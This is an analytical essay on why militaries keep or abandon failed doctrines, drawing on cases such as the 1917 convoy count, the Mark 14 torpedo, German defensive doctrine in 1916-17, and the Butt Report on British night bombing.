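1. In peacetime, a military organisation settles on a few quantities for judging whether a strategy works. Gartner calls the ones that matter most its dominant indicators.
2. Once war begins, commanders follow these figures continuously.
3. They pay most attention to how fast the figures are changing.
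4. If things are getting worse at a steady rate, commanders tend to muddle through. They reconsider the strategy when the deterioration speeds up.
5. They rarely replace the indicators themselves, even when they replace the strategy.

The fourth step is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that two navies each lose merchant ships for four months.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Total |
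|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy A, ships lost | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 520 |
| Increase on the month before | | 20 | 20 | 20 | |
| Navy B, ships lost | 100 | 105 | 125 | 165 | 495 |
| Increase on the month before | | 5 | 20 | 40 | |

Navy A has lost more ships, but its losses rise by 20 every month, and its commanders come to expect that. Navy B's losses rise by 5, then 20, then 40. On Gartner's model, Navy B is more likely to change its strategy because its losses are accelerating. A failure that grows steadily can therefore continue for a long time. An indicator that barely moves is worse, because commanders can't tell from it how badly the war is going, much as an AI developer can't tell from a saturated test whether its models have improved.

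The model also explains why people on the same side disagree about whether they are winning. According to the bookseller Akademika's synopsis, different parts of a government judge success by different indicators. A general who counts enemy dead and a minister who counts his own side's casualties can disagree even if both read their figures correctly.

Gartner tested the model on three wartime decisions: Britain's adoption of convoys in 1917, its failure to change naval policy when German submarines began hunting in groups in the Second World War, and the American decision to scale back in Vietnam after the Tet Offensive of 1968. He also tested it on a peacetime decision, President Carter's attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran. According to Akademika, the model predicted what happened better than two rival models, one based on ordinary organisational behaviour and the other on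 each side simply reacting to the enemy's moves.

The model covers a case where policy stayed the same as well as cases where it changed, which counts in its favour. But four decisions is a small sample, and a researcher who already knows when a strategy changed may be tempted to pick an indicator that shifted at about that time. A convincing application needs documents showing that commanders were watching that indicator before the change.

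Gartner and Posen both expect military organisations to resist change. Posen thinks this resistance ends when a growing foreign threat leads civilians to intervene, while Gartner thinks a sudden change in a familiar statistic can be enough, even if the people in charge and their interests stay the same.

### The convoy count of 1917

In February 1917 Germany began sinking merchant ships around Britain without warning, and by April the losses threatened Britain's ability to stay in the war. The Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, still let most merchant ships sail alone. The alternative was the convoy, in which warships escort a group of merchant ships.

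*Convoys in World War I* recounts several of the Admiralty's objections to convoys. Officers argued that a convoy would make a larger and easier target, would be harder to defend, and would leave ships vulnerable while they gathered at the meeting point. They also thought that the navy could not possibly find enough escorts. Their figures showed that 2,400 vessels a week, or roughly 300 a day, would need one.

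These figures came from customs statistics, which counted every arrival at a port and every departure from one, so a small ship that called at three British ports in a week was counted six times. This suited customs work, but the Admiralty needed to know how many ships were crossing the ocean, because those were the ones it would have to escort through the submarines' main hunting grounds. There were about 140 of them a week, or 20 a day, which would fit into a single convoy, whereas 300 a day would have overwhelmed the navy. The Admiralty had overestimated the task by a factor of about 17.

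Commander Reginald Henderson, a fairly junior officer at the Admiralty, and Norman Leslie of the Ministry of Shipping usually get the credit for finding the error together. Leslie's ministry managed Britain's merchant fleet and had its own records of ocean-going ships. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, Henderson and other reformers in the navy risked their careers by writing memoranda that rebutted the case against convoys and by passing information to the War Cabinet "through the back door".

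The false count probably lasted as long as it did because senior officers at the Admiralty already had other reasons to reject convoys, so they had little cause to check a figure that supported their view. Leslie and Henderson were able to correct it without a new theory of naval war, by using a second set of records that another department had compiled for a different purpose.

Once the number was discredited, the Admiralty acted within weeks. Admiral Jellicoe, the head of the navy, approved a trial at the end of April, and the first convoys sailed in May. Building the full system took much longer. *British Admiralty to Vice Admiral Sir Lewis Bayly, Commander, Southern Ireland*, an August message published by the US Navy's history office, describes homeward convoys from the South Atlantic as still ten days away. Convoys for ships leaving Britain were still only a plan. The US Navy Department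 advised against large convoys because of fog, gales and inexperienced crews.

Convoys greatly reduced losses. In early 1918 Sir Leo Chiozza Money, a junior minister, told the House of Commons that 14.2 million tons of shipping had sailed in homeward ocean convoys by 19 January and that 1.44% of it had been lost, including ships sunk after bad weather had scattered their convoy (Hansard, *Ocean Convoys*, 1918). *Convoys in World War I* puts losses in convoy at a tenth of those among ships that sailed alone. The navy also discovered that each warship could protect more merchant ships than it had assumed. Officers could learn this only by running convoys, not by counting ships more accurately.

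Historians still argue over who deserves the credit for introducing convoys. David Lloyd George, the prime minister, later claimed to have forced them on a reluctant Admiralty by going there in person on 30 April. But Jellicoe had approved the trial three days earlier, which defenders of the Admiralty cite as evidence that it changed its own mind. Political pressure could still have played a part, because the Admiralty knew that the War Cabinet was unhappy and that Lloyd George was coming. The United States had also entered the war on 6 April, which promised more destroyers for escort work.

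As Gartner's model suggests, the sharp rise in sinkings in April helps to explain why the Admiralty reconsidered when it did. The mistaken count in the customs figures helps to explain why it had ruled out convoys, the best alternative, until then. If losses had accelerated and the count had stayed at 2,400, officers would have been just as alarmed but would still have thought convoys impractical.

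### The Mark 14 torpedo

The US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo took much longer to put right. It was the standard weapon of American submarines when the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941, and it had three serious faults. It ran about ten feet too deep. Its magnetic exploder, meant to detect a ship's steel hull and set off the charge beneath it, was unreliable. The backup contact exploder often failed as well. Although the torpedo was a weapon rather than a doctrine, American submarine tactics depended on it, and the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for it, defended it as stubbornly as armies have defended their doctrine.

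The navy's peacetime tests could hardly have revealed the faults. Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-008-3* records that before the war the navy never fired a production torpedo at a real target. It used practice torpedoes with an upward-looking camera in place of the magnetic sensor. If the camera showed the torpedo passing under the target ship, as intended, the testers counted the test as a success. Japan, by contrast, tested live torpedoes extensively against target ships.

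The Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal* explains how the practice torpedo hid the problems. Its head carried water instead of explosive. After each run the head emptied itself, and the lightened torpedo stayed afloat for the navy to collect and use again. The tests therefore never involved the warhead or the exploder. Testers also set the torpedo to run deep to avoid damaging the target ship, so a torpedo that ran even deeper did not look wrong. According to Hackaday's *The Mark 14 Torpedo* (2020), the practice torpedo was also lighter than a real one and did not sink as far.

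Histories of the torpedo often describe a further problem with the instrument that recorded its depth. The torpedo's depth control relied on water pressure, but the flow of water past the moving torpedo lowered the pressure at the sensor, so the torpedo ran too deep. The recorder also measured pressure and had much the same error, so it showed about the intended depth even when the torpedo was well below it.

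The Bureau had some warning. Weapons and Warfare recounts that tests in October 1941 at the navy's torpedo station in Newport, Rhode Island, indicated that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep. Nobody told the submarine commands. After the war began, crews reported that torpedoes were passing under their targets, and the Bureau blamed them for mishandling the weapon. But its chief, Rear Admiral William Blandy, ordered new tests in February and March 1942. These again showed an error of four feet, which Blandy reported to the commander of submarines in the Pacific in a letter of 30 March.

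The true error was more than twice as large. Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded American submarines in the south-west Pacific, found it with a fishing net. On 20 June 1942 his crews hung the net in a bay at Albany, Western Australia, and a submarine fired Mark 14s into it from 850 yards. One torpedo set to run at 10 feet cut a hole at 25. According to an article from the Naval Submarine League, the trials as a whole showed that the torpedo ran 10 to 11 feet deeper than set. Lockwood had no specific approval from the Bureau for the test, which the article describes as a risk to his career. The hole in the net showed the torpedo's depth directly, so any error in the Newport instruments could not affect the result.

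Correcting the depth did not solve the problem, because the faults had hidden one another. If a torpedo passed under a ship and failed to explode, the captain could not tell whether it had run too deep or its magnetic exploder had failed. While crews relied on the magnetic exploder, they had little chance to learn how bad the contact exploder was. In June 1943 the navy ordered them to disable the magnetic exploder. In July the submarine *Tinosa* fired eleven duds under near-perfect conditions (Zimmerman 2013). Lockwood then had his crews fire live torpedoes at an underwater cliff and recover the duds. They also dropped dummy warheads from a cherry picker onto a steel plate set at different angles. These tests showed that the contact exploder was defective, and the Bureau eventually redesigned it.

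| Fault | Main evidence | Official action or decisive test | Months after the US entered the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran about 10 feet too deep | Holes in a fishing net | Official announcement, August 1942 | 8 |
| Unreliable magnetic exploder | Reports from crews in combat | Order to disable it, June 1943 | 18 |
| Defective contact exploder | *Tinosa*'s duds, then cliff and drop tests | Lockwood's tests, August 1943 | 20 |

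Accounts of the scandal differ on how much of the blame belongs to the Bureau. The historian Clay Blair, whom Zimmerman quotes, wrote that it took 21 months of war to isolate the three defects, and that submariners found and fixed every one in the field over the Bureau's "stubborn opposition". NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, also describes the Bureau as reluctant to accept good evidence, but it attributes much of the failure to peacetime cost-cutting. It also blames excessive secrecy and poor communication between the torpedo station and the fleet.

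The Newport tests complicate Blair's version. An office that cared only about its reputation would probably not have ordered a second round, and its chief would not have written to the fleet about the result. The Bureau looked for a fault and found less than half of it, at least partly because its methods were poor. But poor methods cannot explain why the Bureau blamed the crews, or why it kept resisting after the net tests showed it could be badly wrong. Self-interest explains that more easily, because the Bureau was judging its own product and its test results gave it a respectable reason to reject complaints from the people who used it.

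## What has made militaries give up failed doctrine?

Losing does not reliably make an army change how it fights. Harkness and Hunzeker, in *Military Maladaptation*, quote Rosen's remark that history is full of armies and navies that "were defeated and went on being defeated". Scholars looking for more reliable causes of change have mainly proposed pressure from politicians, promotion for officers with new ideas, improvisation by soldiers in the field, and the way an army gathers reports and trains its troops.

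### Civilian intervention and British air defence

Posen's best example of civilians correcting a military is British air defence. In the early 1930s the leaders of the Royal Air Force thought the best protection against bombers was to bomb the enemy harder. Many politicians also believed that defence was hopeless. Stanley Baldwin, a senior minister, told Parliament in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". Yet by the summer of 1940 Britain had a chain of radar stations, control rooms that turned radar sightings into orders for pilots, and enough modern fighters to hold off the German air force.

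Civilians made one of the key decisions. In December 1937 Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister for coordinating defence, argued that Britain had to survive Germany's opening attacks and then win a long war. He said fighters suited that purpose better than bombers and cost less, so Britain did not need to match Germany's bomber force. The Air Staff objected, but the cabinet sided with Inskip.

Rosen replies that the air force had started building the system long before. By 1918 London had observers, telephone lines and a central control room, and the air force kept a version of this network through the 1920s. In the mid-1930s the Air Ministry ordered the designs that became the Hurricane and Spitfire fighters, and set up a scientific committee under Henry Tizard that backed radar. In 1936, before the radar chain existed, pilots at Biggin Hill, an airfield south of London, practised intercepting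 aircraft under direction from the ground. Rosen thinks, more generally, that outsiders know too little about such complicated organisations to impose change on them.

The dates support Rosen on who created the system and Posen on who gave it priority. Inskip could choose fighters only because officers and scientists had spent years making them useful, but without him the air force would probably have kept favouring bombers. Tizard was a civilian invited in by the ministry, so the military did not create the system alone. The bombing doctrine had also not failed by 1937, because no major war had yet tested it. Inskip won an argument about cost and strategy, which is different from getting an organisation to admit that it was wrong.

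### Promotion for officers with new ideas

Rosen's own explanation of peacetime change is about officers' careers. Young officers who specialise in a new kind of warfare take a professional risk, because the people who decide on promotions made their names in the old kind. Rosen argues that change succeeds when senior officers who already have their colleagues' respect create a way for these specialists to reach high rank. Over the years, the specialists come to run the service.

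The American navy gave ambitious officers a way to advance through carrier aviation. Rear Admiral William Moffett, a former battleship captain, ran its aviation bureau from 1921. In 1926 Congress reserved command of carriers and naval air stations for qualified fliers, and some senior officers, including the future wartime chief Ernest King, learned to fly in middle age to qualify. Civilians in Congress therefore helped create the navy's new promotion path.

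De Gaulle, a reformer without such protection, was removed from the French promotion list. But promotion takes a decade or more to change who is in charge, which is far too slow for an army that discovers its mistake during a war. Some armies have changed their doctrine without relying on promotion. The German army of the First World War promoted officers very sparingly, yet a captain helped to write its most important new doctrine.

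### Adaptation from below

In 2006 Adam Grissom reviewed research on military change and found that scholars knew a lot about change led by politicians and senior officers but little about change that began with units in the field. According to *Detecting the Need for Change* (Hunzeker and Harkness, 2020), his review and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan led researchers to study this bottom-up change.

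Theo Farrell's 2010 study of British troops in Helmand, a province of Afghanistan, became one of the most influential answers. Farrell argued that units adapt most readily under four conditions:

- They can see that they are heading for defeat.
- Their army has a poor memory, so it has not drilled them thoroughly in old methods and is slower to dismiss new ones.
- Commanders leave them free to experiment.
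- Leaders change often, which brings in people with less attachment to existing practice.

Farrell found that the British in Helmand met these conditions and shifted from fighting insurgents towards winning over the population. Sergio Catignani disputed this after looking at junior leaders on the front line, and concluded that their units were still concentrating on the enemy. Farrell's evidence came from headquarters, where fairly senior officers had strong incentives to report that they were meeting their goals. He had also tested his model on the same campaign he used to build it.

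Good improvisations can disappear, too. In Vietnam, American soldiers turned supply lorries into "gun trucks" by adding armour and weapons. According to research by Nina Kollars that Hunzeker and Harkness summarise, the army lost or duplicated most of these experiments because knowledge of them was scattered. In Iraq, the army happened to put the technicians working on gun trucks in just two places, and their solutions spread. Poor institutional memory may therefore help soldiers try new things while making it harder for their army to keep the ones that work.

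A British campaign against insurgents in the Southern Cameroons, in West Africa, raises a different difficulty. The conditions for adaptation were all present when a single battalion arrived in 1960, and its officers soon worked out what was going wrong. Liaison officers with French forces reported that one raid that had seemed successful had only pushed the insurgents across the border. A shortage of translators delayed interrogations until the information was out of date. Because the government had not declared an emergency, soldiers could not shoot unless someone shot at them first.

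The officers told London all this bluntly, and the government withdrew the troops anyway. Harkness and Hunzeker conclude from the archives that ministers thought winning wasn't worth delaying independence and sending more soldiers. That may have been a sensible choice for Britain. It also shows that soldiers can correctly detect a failure and still be unable to fix it because civilians block the change.

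### Hunzeker's theory of wartime learning

In *Dying to Learn* (2021), the political scientist Michael Hunzeker asks why some armies learn faster than others during a war. He compares the German, British and French armies on the Western Front, which all had to cross ground that machine guns and artillery had made deadly. They pursued the same solutions: new assault tactics, closer cooperation between infantry, artillery and other weapons, and a deeper, more flexible defence. According to TDHJ's review, Hunzeker considers this the closest thing war offers to a natural laboratory.

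As Hunzeker explained to Filipoff, in an interview also titled *Dying to Learn*, his theory starts from a trade-off. If an army leaves its units alone, they come up with more ideas, but they can also ignore any change they dislike. If it controls them tightly, it can spread a new method quickly, but it silences the people who might have pointed out that the method doesn't work. Earlier scholars tended to label a whole army centralised or decentralised. Hunzeker's point is that an army can be strict about some tasks and relaxed about others. He predicts that it will learn fastest with this combination:

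- **Assessment.** A group of rigorously trained analysts studies what is happening in battle. They have access to the highest commanders and are free to reach unwelcome conclusions.
- **Command.** Senior officers delegate a moderate amount of authority on the battlefield, so that units can try things.
- **Training.** The army keeps tight central control over what its soldiers learn and where they learn it.

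The third part surprises many officers, who tend to think decentralisation helps change. Hunzeker compares training passed on from school to school to a photocopy of a photocopy. Each instructor distorts the new method a little, and some keep teaching the old one because they prefer it. An army would ideally train everybody at once in one place, but none can, so he recommends fewer training sites under a dedicated command.

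Hunzeker and Harkness look more closely at assessment. Commanders rarely lack information. By the end of the war, British headquarters in France was handling 195,000 telegrams a month. Someone has to filter the reports, and can easily filter out the bad news. Hunzeker and Harkness argue that the analysts who do this need specialist knowledge, should include people with recent front-line experience, and must be able to disagree without harming their careers.

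### How the German army changed its defence, 1916–17

Lupfer (1981), in *The Dynamics of Doctrine*, describes the German change in enough detail to compare it with the theory. Until the late summer of 1916, the German army in the west tried to hold its front line almost regardless of losses. At the Somme, where the British and French attacked that July, the German chief of staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, insisted on this even though it packed men in where enemy artillery could hit them most easily. The high command dismissed some commanders who failed to retake lost trenches.

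Better ideas were already available. In 1915 the Germans had captured a French document that described a thin line of outposts, with scattered strongpoints and sheltered reserves behind it. Several officers on the high command's staff wanted to adopt something similar, and some field armies had developed their own techniques. Falkenhayn did not encourage them. In August 1916 Paul von Hindenburg replaced him, and Hindenburg's deputy, Erich Ludendorff, took charge of the problem.

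Ludendorff toured front-line units and demanded accurate accounts, "not a favorable report made to order". Hermann von Kuhl, chief of staff to an army group, sent staff officers to watch battles and had them answer questionnaires afterward. He also invited front-line officers to his headquarters to talk about what had happened. They were reluctant at first but in time spoke openly.

Work on the new defensive doctrine began with a meeting at Cambrai on 8 September. The dozen or so high command officers who handled operations in the west sifted through often contradictory reports and did not settle the text until December. Ludendorff credited the main document to Colonel Max Bauer and Captain Hermann Geyer. Under this document, published on 1 December, defenders aimed to exhaust the attacker while preserving their own strength, and no longer had to hold ground at all costs. A lightly held outpost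 zone came first, then a battle zone one and a half to three kilometres deep, with reserves behind it ready to counterattack before the enemy could settle in. The officer commanding the front battalion controlled any reinforcements that entered his sector, even if their own commander outranked him.

**Allowing dissent.** Colonel Fritz von Lossberg, perhaps the German army's most respected defensive tactician, thought the new rules gave soldiers too much freedom to move back. Ludendorff had Lossberg's critique published as part of an official training directive. Ludendorff was less patient with carelessness. Two German commanders lost their posts for keeping their reserves too far back when the French attacked at Verdun, two weeks after the new doctrine came out.

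**Teaching.** Schools for senior commanders and staff officers opened at Solesmes in February 1917 and at Sedan in March. Nearby infantry and artillery units tried out the ideas there, and the staff took students' comments seriously. Field armies ran their own courses for junior leaders. The high command supplied plenty of live ammunition for practice, even though it was short of munitions.

**Testing in battle.** On 9 April the British attacked near Arras and broke into the German positions. Ludendorff feared that seven months of work had been wasted. He telephoned men who had fought there and decided that the principles were sound but that the Sixth Army had applied them badly.

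Defenders of a failed doctrine often reach that conclusion, and the American torpedo bureau said much the same about its submarine crews. The evidence for it was better here, because divisional histories record that the Sixth Army's instructions to its counterattack units departed from the doctrine. Ludendorff then made Lossberg, the doctrine's critic, chief of staff of the army that had failed. Lossberg moved the reserves forward and reorganised the artillery. When the British attacked again on 14 April, some battalions lost two-thirds of their leading troops and were back where they had started within hours.

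The German high command issued revised editions of its doctrine in March and September. In October the British began making shallow attacks that stopped before the main German reserves could strike. The Germans responded by putting more men in the front line, suffered heavier casualties, and went back to holding it thinly.

Lupfer cites one estimate of 85,000 German and 142,000 British losses in the spring fighting around Arras, but casualty figures from the war are unreliable. The Germans were also lucky to capture the French plan for the other major offensive that April, so that offensive's failure is weaker evidence for their doctrine. The process was also a burden. Kuhl complained of endless paperwork, and commanders resented headquarters telephoning their staffs behind their backs. Much of Lupfer's account comes from participants' memoirs, which he warns readers to use with caution.

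### Why the British and French learned more slowly

The French army understood the value of a deep defence early. Joseph Joffre, its commander-in-chief, warned against crowding the front line in January 1915, nearly two years before the Germans adopted their new doctrine, but many of his commanders ignored him. In a review of *Dying to Learn*, Kihntopf (2022) summarises Hunzeker's explanation that French generals and politicians were absorbed in personal and political quarrels, distrusted the ordinary soldier, and never turned good ideas into standard practice.

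Britain's trouble came more from its small staff and its habits as a colonial army. In 1914 it had fewer than 450 General Staff officers for about 247,000 soldiers, or roughly one for every 550. Germany had 3,000 for about 761,000, or one for every 250. The British force in France then grew from six divisions to seventy in little over two years. Its headquarters stopped rotating senior staff officers to the front because too many were being killed. After nearly 58,000 British casualties on the first day of the Somme, headquarters mainly concluded that it should plan attacks even more carefully.

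In February 1917 British headquarters created a Training Branch to analyse lessons and write doctrine. Hunzeker and Harkness think the branch helped the army recognise that advancing in long lines behind an artillery barrage was failing. The timing fits, but units had been experimenting with other methods since mid-1916, so headquarters might have changed its mind that spring without it.

| | German army | British army | French army |
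|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Pre-war methods for collecting and analysing battle reports | No dedicated analysis at headquarters until February 1917 | Good ideas, but no reliable way to adopt them |
| Command | Front-line commanders controlled the local battle | Staffs tightened control as the army grew | Units often waited for orders |
| Training | More central than its rivals', and increasingly so | Largely left to units; fully central only in mid-1918 | Infantry training never fully central |

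Not all historians accept that the Germans learned best. Philpott and Boff argue that all three armies adapted quickly and appropriately, each in its own way, and that general theories of military innovation have only limited use here. The comparison is also flawed because in 1916 and 1917 the Germans were mostly defending in the west, while the British and French had to attack, which was harder. According to Kihntopf, the British had caught up by the end of the war, which Germany lost.

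It may also be that Ludendorff made the difference and the organisation mattered little. Hunzeker accepts that the German army would not have adopted its new assault tactics wholesale without Ludendorff's support, but points out that much of the thinking behind them took place under Falkenhayn. The change in defence looks similar, since the staff had the idea before Ludendorff arrived but it became doctrine only afterwards. Hunzeker's theory explains why a usable idea was available and why it reached the trenches better than it explains why a commander chose to adopt it.

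### The unescorted bombers of 1943

Before the Second World War, American air officers came to believe that heavily armed bombers flying in tight formation could fight their way to a target by day without fighter escorts. The British tried daylight raids in 1939 and lost so many bombers that they switched to flying at night. The Americans thought their better-armed aircraft, in larger formations, would do better.

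On 17 August 1943 the US Eighth Air Force sent 376 bombers to attack Schweinfurt and Regensburg, deep in Germany, and lost 60. On 14 October it sent 291 to Schweinfurt and lost another 60, about one in five. Crews had to complete 25 missions before they could go home. About 28% of crews would finish at a loss rate of 5% per mission, but fewer than four in a thousand would at 20%.

The gunners' claims still made the raids look worthwhile. They claimed to have shot down 186 German fighters on 14 October, when the true number was around 40. Several gunners often fired at the same aircraft and each believed he had hit it, so they were not necessarily lying. Commanders could not misjudge bomber losses in the same way, because they knew how many aircraft had taken off and could count how many came back.

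The belief had begun to weaken before the worst raids. In June 1943 Henry Arnold, head of the US Army Air Forces, gave his staff about six months to find a fighter that could escort bombers all the way into Germany. Robert Lovett, a civilian official in the War Department, had been pressing him for one. The October losses ended deep raids without escort. Long-range P-51 Mustangs arrived in December, and in February 1944 the Americans resumed deep raids in force, with fighter escorts.

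The air force had strong evidence in August against its assumption that bombers could defend themselves, but it went back to Schweinfurt in October. It stopped relying on that assumption when the losses became unbearable, and by then it had an alternative on the way. Officers found the change easier to accept because the air force kept its larger commitment to daylight precision bombing, whose value they had joined the war to prove.

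### A public withdrawal in 2008

Most of these reversals happened during combat and without much public explanation. An exception came in August 2008 at US Joint Forces Command, which developed doctrine and training for the American services to use together. Its commander, General James Mattis, announced in a memorandum to his staff that the command would stop using and promoting "effects-based operations". Under this approach, planners treated an enemy as a system of connected parts and tried to calculate which actions would produce the effects they wanted.

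Mattis argued that the approach assumed planners could predict how an enemy would react, and that it demanded more knowledge of the enemy than anyone could have. It also, in his view, burdened commanders with jargon and elaborate procedures. He cited Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon, where he thought similar ideas had contributed to Israel's poor performance. He accepted that some of the techniques were useful for attacking systems such as power grids, whose behaviour is easier to predict. Military journals published the guidance, so officers outside the command could read his reasoning and answer it.

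Several did, many of them from the air force, where the approach had its strongest supporters. They objected that Mattis had condemned an over-elaborate version and that the basic idea of planning from a desired result was sound. They could also fairly say that he had run no trial. He had made the decision after weighing the experience of recent wars, and his successor could have reversed it just as easily. Nobody has shown that American forces planned better afterwards. But his critics knew exactly what he had withdrawn, what he had kept and why.

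## When has changing doctrine made matters worse?

Political scientists have mostly studied military changes that worked. Rosen looked for clear cases of bad innovation in the American armed forces and reported finding none. Kuo (2022) argues in *Dangerous Changes* that innovation can also weaken an armed force, and that this is most likely when the force has more commitments than its resources can cover. It then gives up working abilities to free resources for new ones before it has good evidence that the new ones work.

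### Britain's all-tank brigades

*The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, an earlier conference paper (Kuo, 2021), explains how this happens. Suppose a government gives its army more to do and less money. Ministers could drop some commitments or raise the budget, but either would hurt them politically, so a new way of fighting that promises more power for less money appeals to everyone. Officers who fear for their service's future interpret weak evidence generously and dismiss critics. They pay for the new units by cutting back the old ones. When war comes, the new units can't win alone, and the army has lost the skills that those units were supposed to replace. If commitments grow or resources shrink, but not both, the army has a reason to change but isn't desperate enough to gamble.

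The British army between the wars is Kuo's main case. It shrank from 3.5 million men to 350,000 within about two years of the armistice, while the empire it policed grew to a quarter of the globe. J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart, the best-known tank enthusiasts, thought fast formations almost entirely of tanks could make up for the shortage of men. The tanks would drive into the enemy's rear and wreck its headquarters while the infantry and artillery looked on as "interested spectators". Fuller claimed that one such division would be worth at least four ordinary ones.

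The army's tests of the idea went badly. In 1927 its experimental mechanised force had to capture high ground, but an ordinary infantry division marched overnight and got there first. In 1928 the same division fought a similar force to a standstill. In 1934 a larger mobile force lost to infantry who blocked its retreat with mines and anti-tank guns, but the Royal Tank Corps blamed the commander and kept the theory.

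The enthusiasts had some fair objections to these tests. The army was so poor that a single experimental tank could cost more than the year's budget for tank experiments, and the officer who ran the 1928 exercises admitted that he had designed them to expose the force's limitations. Liddell Hart also complained that the umpires used flags to represent anti-tank guns, and that flags were far cheaper than guns. But he was much stricter about evidence against the tanks than about evidence for them, because he had treated the 1927 season as proof that a mechanised force could strike freely.

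By 1939 the British armoured division had one infantry battalion, whereas four later became standard. From 1941 it fought the Germans in the North African desert, the kind of open country its designers had hoped for. The Germans pushed anti-tank guns forward and lured British tanks onto them. British artillery could have suppressed those guns, but it was usually too far back and had no standard method for supporting fast tanks. Britain lost repeatedly, although it began almost every battle with more tanks, infantry and artillery. It then retrained for nearly two months and won the Second Battle of El Alamein, in October 1942, with rehearsed infantry attacks behind artillery barrages, much as it had fought in 1918.

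That recovery supports Kuo's account, since the army improved as it restored what it had discarded. But by October 1942 it also had new American Sherman tanks and a larger advantage in numbers, and its opponents were short of fuel. The comparison with Germany is also weaker than it looks. The German army was small and poor too, but it had a narrower mission and kept its tanks, infantry and artillery working together. It also dropped a plan for guerrilla war after it failed in exercises. Kuo uses Germany only to illustrate a healthier process, so the theory is tested directly on only one army here.

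Historians disagree about what went wrong in Britain. Searle (2023), in *The Great Doctrine Disaster*, argues that British thinking about tanks was coherent and innovative until 1935, when the army suppressed a new manual on tank training. On this account, the army also chose to mechanise the cavalry instead of expanding the Royal Tank Corps, and replaced coordinated manuals with scattered pamphlets. If this is right, the army went wrong by dropping a sound approach, and the early tank enthusiasts deserve less of the blame.

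*The Innovation Gamble*, Magula's 2026 dissertation, compares eight peacetime innovations, including British and German armour, and finds that they lasted when the organisation first tested the concept rigorously and controlled all the parts that had to change together. This is compatible with Kuo's theory, because a shortage of money is one reason to skip tests. It is also more hopeful, since an overstretched service can't easily cut its commitments but may still be able to insist on a proper trial. The British exercises suggest that a trial isn't enough if nobody has agreed beforehand what would count as failure.

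### The Butt Report

Britain's switch to night bombing after its daylight losses of 1939 solved the problem of losses but hid a problem with accuracy. The official historians Webster and Frankland (1961) report in *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany* that the Whitley bombers dropping leaflets over Germany by night went four months without a loss in battle, whereas Bomber Command lost 12 of the 22 Wellington bombers that fought in a single daylight operation that December. But before the war, Bomber Command's planners had doubted that night bombing could do much against precise targets.

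Commanders could not see where bombs fell in the dark, so they relied on the crews' reports. War on the Rocks' *Aerial Bombardment and Hitting the Broad Side of a Barn* describes the early ones as encouraging. In the summer of 1941 Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, asked David Bensusan-Butt, a young economist on his staff, to check the reports.

Some bombers carried cameras that photographed the ground as they attacked. Butt compared more than 600 of these photographs, taken between 2 June and 25 July, with the crews' claims, and reported on 18 August.

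| Aircraft that reported attacking their target | Share that came within five miles of it |
|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region | 1 in 10 |
| Any target, full moon | 2 in 5 |
| Any target, new moon | 1 in 15 |

Five miles was a generous standard. A circle of that radius covers about 79 square miles, so a crew could bomb an empty field and still count as having reached the target. Butt also counted only aircraft whose crews claimed to have attacked, so the share of all bombers sent out that came within five miles was even lower.

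Senior air force commanders disputed the figures. The photographs covered only a minority of flights, and a missing picture of the target did not prove that a crew had missed it. Cherwell replied that the figures, even if inaccurate, were striking enough to show that navigation had to improve. The raids of 1 October soon supported him. Bomber Command sent aircraft to Karlsruhe and Stuttgart, in south-west Germany, but Webster and Frankland list 27 other places where people reported them, from Aachen on the Belgian border to Chemnitz in the east.

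Bomber Command responded in several ways. After losing 37 of 400 aircraft on the night of 7 November, it received orders to conserve its strength until spring. It set up a section of scientists to study its operations. From March 1942 it used Gee, which let navigators work out their position by comparing the arrival times of radio pulses from stations in Britain. It later added better radio aids and a force of selected crews who marked targets for the rest.

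The air force also chose easier targets. In February 1942 the Air Ministry told Bomber Command to focus its attacks on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the air force, made clear that crews should aim at built-up areas rather than particular dockyards or factories. This policy was called area bombing. Over the rest of the war, Allied bombing killed hundreds of thousands of German civilians.

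### Better aim or a bigger target

A rough calculation separates the two changes. It assumes that bombs scatter around the target in a bell-shaped pattern, so the share landing within *r* miles is 1 − exp(−*r*²/*k*). Butt's overall figure of one-third within five miles makes *k* about 62. The calculation treats a factory as a circle with a half-mile radius and a city as one with a two-mile radius.

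| | Accuracy of summer 1941 | Average error halved |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs within half a mile (factory) | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Bombs within two miles (city) | 6.3% | 22.9% |

Halving the error gives about four times as many hits on the factory. Aiming at the city instead gives about fifteen times as many hits on the target, even if no crew bombs more accurately. The model is crude, since crews who were completely lost did not scatter neatly around any point, but it shows how easily the new target could make the force look more effective. Even so, the official history published by the Government of Canada describes eight raids on German cities in April 1942, after Gee had arrived, as "every bit as bad as before".

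Webster and Frankland trace area bombing to tactical limits. The force could not survive by day or find a factory by night, so it attacked what it could find. They quote Portal's sensible principle that the best economic target "is not worth pursuing if it is not tactically attainable". The alternatives were to keep losing crews over targets they couldn't hit, or to stop bombing Germany when Britain had no other way to attack it directly.

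But Portal wrote this on 4 July 1941, six weeks before Butt reported. Richard Overy argues in *The Bombing War* (2013) that the air force was already turning to city attacks, partly because of what it had learned from German raids on Britain, so the Butt Report cannot have been the cause. Tami Davis Biddle's *Rhetoric and Reality in Air Warfare* (2002) traces the idea to a belief in the 1920s that bombing's greatest effect was on morale. On these readings, the discovery that bombers could not hit factories gave airmen another reason to attack cities, which many of them already favoured.

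The later record supports Overy and Biddle more than the argument from necessity. By 1944 Bomber Command could hit railway yards and oil plants, yet about half its bombs fell on cities in the last three months of that year. If area bombing had been only a stopgap for poor aim, it should have declined much further as aim improved.

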